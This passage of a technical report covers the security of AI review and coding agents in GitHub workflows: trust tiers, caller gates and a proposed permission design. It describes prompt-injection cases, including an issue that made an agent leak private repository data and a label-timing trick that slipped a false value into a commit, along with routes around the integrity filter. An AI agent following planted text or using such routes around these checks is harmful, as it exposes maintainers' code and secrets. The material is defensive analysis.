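If a thief uses a colleague's stolen account, the agent treats the thief like any other contributor because it gives no extra weight to the colleague's name. To plant standing instructions for the agent, the thief would have to deceive the second person who must approve them.

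However, a workflow file defines the separation, and the thief can edit that file. Under the `pull_request` trigger the edited version runs, so the thief could delete the separate writing job, give the agent every available secret, or take the secrets directly. The separation therefore protects the project much better from strangers' text than from someone with write access.

The old bot token makes this worse. If the maintainer leaves it as a secret in the invoice library, the thief can take it by editing a workflow and gain write access to all 40 repositories without manipulating an agent. The maintainer has to revoke the token as well as stop using it. After that, the thief can reach only the 3 repositories that the colleague's account could already access, and the agent doesn't add any.

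The thief might also change the writing job so that it approves the pull request instead of commenting on it. GitHub (2022) introduced a setting that controls whether workflows can approve pull requests, because a person could use such an approval to satisfy the approval rule and merge a change that nobody else had reviewed. GitHub initially left these approvals on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so the maintainer should make sure they are off.

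### A wrong verdict passes every check

The writing job can count comments, remove links and confirm the target, but it can't check whether "no security problems found" is true, because a false verdict has the same form as a true one. GitHub acknowledges the remaining risk that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. It recommends monitoring and periodic review, which may reveal a pattern of bad verdicts but will often come too late to stop a single malicious change.

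Neither meaning of "untrusted" solves this problem for a review agent. An agent can refuse every instruction in a pull request and still accept a false technical argument, because weighing the author's arguments is part of reviewing. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that withholding the description removes one source of such arguments, but the agent still has to read the code, which the attacker also wrote.

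The damage from a wrong review verdict depends on what the project lets the verdict decide. A verdict posted as a comment can only influence a person. Since September, each Copilot review has included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. GitHub says this assessment does not count toward the merge requirements by itself, but a busy maintainer may still give it a lot of weight.

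If an administrator lets Copilot's approval count toward those needed to change the protected branch, then in the reach model anyone who can mislead Copilot gains one of those approvals. The newcomer would still need somebody with write access to merge the change, but the thief and the malicious insider would not. A project that lets an agent's approval count should therefore choose a reviewer that takes its instructions from the protected branch.

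A safer arrangement lets the agent's warnings delay a merge but never lets its approval replace a person's. If an attacker suppresses these warnings, the project still has the human review it would have had without the agent. An attacker could also provoke false warnings, perhaps to delay an urgent security fix, but a maintainer can override them. This arrangement assumes that people review as carefully after a clean report from the agent as they would without one, which is doubtful in a project that adopted the agent to save its reviewers time.

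## How trust tiers for contributors are set and where they fail

The rebuilt review agent can treat everyone's text alike because it can only comment. An agent that writes code or closes issues has to treat a maintainer's request differently from a stranger's, so projects use trust tiers. A trust tier is a level assigned to a contributor or a piece of content that determines what an agent may read or do in response.

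GitHub's integrity filter has the most fully documented trust tiers. The filter is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), so the rules may still change.

### Five levels and the order of the rules

The filter gives each issue, pull request, comment and commit one of five levels. GitHub ranks them as follows, from highest to lowest.

| Level | What it covers |
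|---|---|
| Merged | Pull requests that someone has merged, and commits in the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Content from owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from a branch inside a public repository; everything in a private repository; content from trusted bots and listed trusted users |
| Unapproved | Content from contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Content from people with no association with the repository, and from first-time users with no history |
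| Blocked | Anything from a user on the block list |

A workflow's owner sets a minimum trust level, and the agent receives only items at or above that level. The lowest minimum available is "none", and blocked users rank below it, so their content never reaches the agent.

An item's starting level depends on its author's association with the repository, whether anyone has merged it, and whether the repository is private. The filter then applies the first of these rules that fits:

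1. If the author is on the block list, the item becomes "blocked".
2. If the item has a refusal label, it falls to "none".
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the item rises to "approved", unless it already ranks higher.
4. If the item has an approval label, it rises in the same way.
5. Otherwise, it keeps its starting level.

An optional feature also counts emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart from an owner, member or collaborator raises an item to "approved", and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to "none". According to GitHub Next, disapproval overrides the trusted list, approval labels and approving reactions, but the block list overrides everything.

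Here is how the filter would rate comments from the four people in the invented project.

| Author | Association | In the public invoice library | In a private repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Owner or member | Approved | Approved |
| Colleague | Collaborator or member | Approved | Approved |
| Returning contributor | Contributor | Unapproved | Approved, if this person has access |
| Newcomer | None, or first-time contributor | None or unapproved | Approved, if this person has access |

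Suppose the newcomer reports a bug and the maintainer gives the issue an approval label, which raises it to "approved". If the colleague then adds a refusal label, the issue falls to "none". It stays there even if the maintainer adds the newcomer to the trusted list, because the refusal rule comes first.

Every member of the organization that owns a repository counts as "approved" there, even without write access. If the colleague is a member, their comments therefore count as approved in all 40 repositories, although they can write to only 3. In the reach model's earlier result, a narrower token and local approval limited a thief with the colleague's account to 3 repositories. That result holds only if the colleague is an outside collaborator on those 3.

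### Which minimum suits which agent

GitHub Next recommends a minimum of "merged" for agents that review or refactor code, so that they never see outside contributions that nobody has reviewed. That suits an agent that refactors existing code, but an agent meant to review the newcomer's pull request could not fetch it. GitHub also allows "approved" for code review, which would let the agent fetch the colleague's pull request but not the newcomer's.

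An agent that reviews strangers' work needs its minimum trust level set to "none". GitHub suggests that level for jobs such as spam detection, as long as nobody applies the agent's output without review. The rebuilt review agent meets that condition because it posts one comment for a person to read.

GitHub Next recommends "approved" for documentation agents, which limits them to text from people with a formal role in the project. It recommends "unapproved" for agents that sort new issues, to admit regular contributors but exclude unknown accounts. The second setting is awkward because many useful bug reports come from users who have never contributed code. GitHub's *Example*, a guide for maintainers of public projects, claims that its sorting agent "sees all incoming content" but sets that agent's minimum to "unapproved". The agent would therefore miss reports from people with no association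 with the project, who fall below that minimum.

GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) recorded 439 blocked items across 13 workflow runs in GitHub's own repository during one week. Two workflows that sort issues accounted for 315 of them, or 72 percent. The count may include the same issue several times, but both agents were clearly missing much of the material they were meant to sort.

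The filter checks what an agent requests through GitHub's MCP server or command-line program, but GitHub's reference describes no such check on files that an earlier step copied to the runner. A project therefore shouldn't assume that the filter covers a stranger's code once the workflow has fetched it.

### Defaults, especially in private repositories

GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) dates the current defaults to version 0.60.0, released on March 17. If a workflow's owner sets no minimum, it defaults to "approved" for a public repository and "none" for a private or internal one.

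The reference listed the same defaults in May. It also listed the rules that count as approved everything in a private repository and every pull request from a branch inside a public one. In late July, GitHub's guide still described the public default and the branch rule the same way, but it didn't cover private repositories. Companies should check the rule for private repositories in the version they run.

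If the rule still applies, raising a private repository's minimum from "none" to "approved" has almost no effect, because nearly everything there is already approved. Only refusal labels, disapproving reactions and the block list would make a difference. The company would have to use those to exclude some authors' unreviewed comments but not others', because raising the minimum to "merged" excludes all unreviewed comments.

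GitHub's reason for the rule is that only collaborators can access a private repository. This is a reasonable defense against outsiders, but not against a malicious employee or a thief with an employee's token, who are the main attackers a private repository faces. It also doesn't cover text from outsiders that employees paste in.

The rule for branches has the same weakness, since it keeps out the newcomer but not a thief with the colleague's account.

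### How text gets a higher level than it deserves

A small merged fix moves a newcomer from "none" to "unapproved" at most. Further fixes don't raise the trust level of their comments, so a contributor with two merged pull requests is at the same level as one with two hundred.

The merged pull request, however, rises to the top trust level. Whoever merged it accepted the code, but the newcomer wrote the description and can normally edit it after the merge. GitHub's reference doesn't mention edits lowering the level. If they don't, the newcomer could get a typo fix merged, then rewrite its description to put new text in front of even an agent that reads only merged content. A project could test this in a few minutes with two accounts.

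Approval labels carry a different risk, because GitHub Next describes a maintainer applying them but the reference mentions no check on who did. People with GitHub's triage role, who help manage issues, can add and remove labels without write access. Agents can also apply labels if their owner allows it. One of GitHub Next's sample approval labels is "triaged", which an issue-sorting agent might well use. A returning contributor could then write an issue that persuades the agent to add the label, which would approve the issue. Projects should allow only people to apply approval labels.

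GitHub does check who made a reaction, but people use a thumbs-up for many purposes. A maintainer who agrees that a bug is annoying may not realize that the same click lets agents with more permissions read the report. A thief could also use reactions to hide warnings. If a maintainer comments that nobody should merge a certain change, a thief using a colleague's stolen account could give the comment a thumbs-down, and agents with a minimum above "none" would no longer see it.

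Trusted bots can also accidentally give a stranger's text more trust than it should have. GitHub's guide lists github-actions as a recognized bot, and the rebuilt review agent comments under that account. If the newcomer's pull request misleads the agent, the agent's mistaken comment gets the "approved" trust level.

A minimum trust level also doesn't limit which repositories an agent can read. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes GitLost, a July 2026 attack by Noma Security in which a public issue led a workflow agent to reveal data from private repositories. A minimum of "approved" should block an outsider's issue, so the workflow probably had a lower minimum or received the text by a route the filter doesn't cover. A separate setting that lists the repositories an agent may read could still have protected the private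 ones. If the owner leaves this setting out, the agent may read every repository its token can open.

### Blocking a stolen account

Malicious comments from a compromised maintainer's account stay approved until somebody notices and blocks the account, as GitHub Next concedes. GitHub lets a security team keep one block list for a whole organization. Each workflow checks the list when it runs, so nobody has to edit dozens of files during an emergency.

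Many workflows run set-up steps that fetch text from GitHub before the agent starts, and the block list does not apply to these steps. A proxy filters what they receive, but it applies only the minimum level and the list of permitted repositories. If the colleague's account is stolen and the project blocks it, a set-up step can still fetch the thief's comments and save them in a file for the agent.

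Blocking also affects only what agents read. The thief can still edit workflows until somebody removes the account's write access and revokes its tokens.

The organization can also store its trusted users and approval labels centrally. These lists are settings rather than repository files, so changing them doesn't require a pull request that a colleague could review. Anyone who can edit the settings can give an account approved status in every workflow that uses the lists.

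### Caller gates in the Claude and Codex actions

Anthropic's action checks who triggered a run before Claude starts. On issue and pull-request events, that person must have write access. On every event, the action rejects any bot the project hasn't listed, partly to keep bots from starting Claude in a loop. OpenAI's Codex action also requires write access by default, but a project can allow additional users.

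In the invoice library, both gates would let in the maintainer and the colleague but block the returning contributor and the newcomer, no matter how many of their fixes the project had merged. Nobody can therefore get past either gate by making small contributions, but an honest newcomer can't ask the agent for help, and Anthropic's action reports a failed run that the newcomer can't fix.

That inconvenience gives maintainers a reason to loosen the restriction. Anthropic's setting for users without write access accepts a wildcard that admits everyone. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's own example for sorting issues used the wildcard and posted the agent's summaries where anyone could read them. Many projects copied the example. Since February, an automatic check in Anthropic's repository has commented on any pull request that adds or changes this setting, asking for a security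 review (OctavianGuzu, 2026, *Add non-write users check workflow*).

Projects also have to decide which bots to trust. Anthropic lets them allow all bots with a wildcard, whereas OpenAI makes them name each custom bot. *Poisoning Claude Code*, published in June by the security researcher RyotaK (2026), describes a flaw in Anthropic's action that could have let an attacker compromise any repository using the Claude Code workflow, including Anthropic's own. The main attack route involved a bot. RyotaK adds that attackers had already exploited variants of the related misconfigurations. The Hacker News advises projects to use version 1.0.94 or later of the action.

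A gate that correctly limits who can start an agent can still let an untrusted user's text into the run. The Hacker News describes an attacker who can edit issues but can't start Claude. The attacker waits for a trusted user's issue to start the agent, then changes the issue before Claude reads it.

Anthropic's action tries to prevent such changes by ignoring comments written or edited after the run's starting time. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a way around this in version 1.0.185. Suppose the returning contributor now has the triage role, and the maintainer starts the agent by labelling an issue at 10:01. The contributor posts a comment at 10:02, then removes the label and puts it back at 10:03. The action takes its starting time from the last time anyone applied that label, so the cutoff moves to 10:03 and the agent reads the comment.

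Jha tested this on local copies with artificial credentials. The maintainer told Claude to copy a value from the discussion into a file, and the late comment contained a false value but no instructions to Claude. Claude committed and pushed the false value in all three runs. When Jha removed the second labelling, or required the maintainer to do it, the comment did not reach Claude.

The attack needs a suitable workflow and good timing. Anthropic rated it high severity, 7.5 out of 10, but Jha had no confirmation of a fix by August 24. Until a fix is confirmed, a project can limit its trigger label to people with write access or start the agent another way.

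These flaws matter little to a thief who has the colleague's account, or to a malicious colleague, because either can pass the gate using that account.

### Approval before a newcomer's workflow runs

GitHub can hold a newcomer's workflow until a maintainer approves it. A project can require this for every outside contributor's run or only for a person's first contributions. The narrower setting saves maintainers work, but a contributor can escape it by getting a typo fix merged, which is the weakness OWASP criticizes.

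With the `pull_request` trigger, an attacker who bypasses the approval requirement gains little more than computing time. The loss is more serious if approval was the project's main protection for an agent. Projects shouldn't rely on this setting to control `pull_request_target`, which needs its own restrictions.

Honest newcomers have to wait for approval, perhaps for days if the project has one volunteer maintainer. Requiring approval for every run makes returning contributors wait too. It may also make the check less useful, because a maintainer who approves dozens of harmless runs will probably read the next one less carefully.

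### Vouch and shared lists

Vouch bases trust in contributors on a list that people maintain. Mitchell Hashimoto created it to help open-source projects deal with a flood of worthless AI-generated pull requests (Willison, 2026, *Vouch*). Hashimoto calls the system experimental and says that the Ghostty project uses it (mitchellh, 2026, *Vouch*).

A collaborator vouches for someone by posting a short comment, and a workflow adds that person's username to a file in the repository. Collaborators can also denounce someone. When an unvouched person opens a pull request, the project can close it automatically. Each project decides whom to vouch for and what that status allows.

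In Vouch, merging a fix doesn't vouch for its author, so a newcomer can't become vouched by correcting a typo unless the project adopts that policy. But the person who used the name Jia Tan would easily have qualified after months of good work on xz. A vouch means somebody thinks a person's contributions deserve attention. It is weak evidence that an agent can safely follow that person's instructions, and Vouch isn't designed to provide stronger evidence of that.

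By default, collaborators with the triage role can vouch for people on GitHub. Someone who stole a collaborator's account could vouch for several new accounts, which would remain vouched for after the owner recovered the stolen one. The project would have to find and reverse every vouch the thief made.

Projects can also use one another's lists, so that a person trusted by one project automatically gets the same status in the others, even if that trust was a mistake. In a hypothetical example, ten projects share their lists, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly vouching for a certain attacker. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, and the other projects then accept the attacker too. Sharing lists therefore exposes every project to the mistakes of the least careful one.

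When projects share their lists, one project's denunciation can warn the rest, but it can also shut an honest newcomer out of ten projects after a quarrel with one maintainer. Projects that share lists should probably treat an outside vouch as a reason to look at a contributor's work, and require a local vouch before giving them any more trust.

Vouch is harder for newcomers than the other schemes because they must find someone to vouch for them before they can submit code. The version of its pull request check that Hashimoto described in February uses `pull_request_target`, so public projects still using that version will have to allow the trigger explicitly once GitHub starts blocking it by default.

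The table compares what the newcomer gains when the project merges one small fix.

| Scheme | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity filter | Comments at "none" or "unapproved" | Comments at "unapproved"; the pull request itself at "merged" |
| Claude and Codex caller gates | Can't start the agent | Still can't start it |
| Approval of first workflow runs only | Runs wait for a maintainer | Later runs start at once |
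| Approval of every outsider's runs | Runs wait for a maintainer | Runs still wait |
| Vouch | Needs a vouch to contribute | No further status by default |

### A tier design for the invented project

The design below draws on these schemes and the earlier evidence, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Its main idea is to give each person three separate tiers in each repository: one for starting an agent, one for having an agent read their text, and one for causing an agent to write. Most of the failures above occur when a project treats permission for one of these as permission for another.

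| Person | May start | Whose agents may read their text | What they may cause an agent to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Any agent | Any agent | A proposed change |
| Colleague, in 3 repositories | Any agent | Any agent | A proposed change |
| Returning contributor | The review agent, up to a generous limit | The review agent; others after endorsement | One comment |
| Newcomer | The review agent, up to a low limit | The review agent; others after endorsement | One comment |

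In the other 37 repositories, the colleague has the newcomer's tiers. The tiers follow current write access, not membership of the organization.

A newcomer gets a review without waiting for approval or for someone to vouch for them. This is safe only because the review agent has no access to secrets and can't change code. GitHub's system already lets a project cap how often each user can start a workflow, which limits the cost. A merged fix only raises that cap, so an attacker who has a string of typo fixes merged just gets more reviews.

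For writing, the run should take the lowest tier of anyone involved. If s is the tier of the person who started the agent, and c₁, c₂ and so on are the tiers of the authors whose text it has read, then the tier for writing is

W = min(s, c₁, c₂, …).

This combines Biba's low-water mark with GitLab's composite identity. Suppose the maintainer asks an agent to fix the bug in the newcomer's issue. Once the agent has read the issue, W drops to the newcomer's tier, and the agent may only comment. The maintainer has to endorse the issue before the agent can propose a change.

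An endorsement should cover only the exact text the maintainer saw, and should lapse if anyone edits that text. It should never raise text above the endorser's tier, and agents should not be able to endorse anything. An agent's comments keep the value of W from the run that produced them, so a summary of the newcomer's issue doesn't become trusted just because an agent posted it.

Some changes need a second person's approval no matter who proposes them. These include changes to workflow files, agent configuration files, dependency lists, releases, and the lists of trusted users and approval labels. GitHub's *Safe Update Specification* (2026), a draft from July, sets out which changes to an agent workflow need review, including new secrets, new packaged actions and different triggering events.

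A thief can run an altered workflow from a side branch, so the project also has to protect the publishing secret itself by withholding it from every job until a second person approves that run. The approver cannot be the person who proposed the change or the person who asked an agent to write it.

Every tier should also expire, because the October campaign reached repositories that had been inactive for a decade. Write access might lapse after 90 days without use, and a vouch or a place on the trusted list after a year, though the exact periods are a matter of judgment. When somebody reports a stolen account, one procedure should remove its write access, revoke its tokens, add it to the block list, and cancel every endorsement made from it since the last date the owner is sure they had control.

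| Rule | Newcomer who turns out to be an attacker | Thief with the colleague's account | Thief with the maintainer's account | Malicious colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with write access start the more powerful agents | Stops direct starts | No effect in 3 repositories | No effect | No effect in 3 repositories |
| More powerful agents read only endorsed or trusted text | Stops planted text unless someone endorses or pastes it | No effect in 3 repositories | No effect | No effect in 3 repositories |
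| Writing follows the lowest tier in the run | Limits the attacker to a comment | Keeps agents from adding to the 3 repositories | No effect | Keeps agents from adding to the 3 repositories |
| Second person approves sensitive changes and releases | Stops a release unless that person is deceived | Stops a release unless the thief deceives that person or has a second account | Fails if the maintainer can turn the rule off | Stops a release unless that person is deceived or complicit |
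| Access expires | Little effect | Helps only if the account was dormant | Helps only if the account was dormant | No effect on an active employee |
| Fast revocation | Stops repeated attempts from one account | Limits damage after discovery | Limits damage if another administrator can act | Limits damage after discovery |

The first three rules mainly protect against outsiders. They only keep an agent from adding to the access that a credential thief or malicious colleague already has. The second person's approval protects the release from both the thief and the colleague.

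Revocation is usually too slow to prevent the first theft, as in the attack on the Nx contributor, but it limits what happens afterwards.

The maintainer's account remains the weak point because it has administrative rights over all 40 repositories and can be used to switch the rules off. The maintainer could move those rights to a separate account, used only for changing settings and protected by its own physical security key. A thief who stole the everyday account would then face the same release rule as everybody else. Changing settings would be slightly less convenient for the maintainer.

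A project with only one maintainer can't require a second person to approve releases. It could instead hold each release for a day and send a notice to an address that the maintainer's everyday account doesn't control. Nx discovered the malicious version of its extension through a routine notice of this kind, and with a day's delay nobody would have installed it by then. However, the delay would also hold up urgent security fixes.
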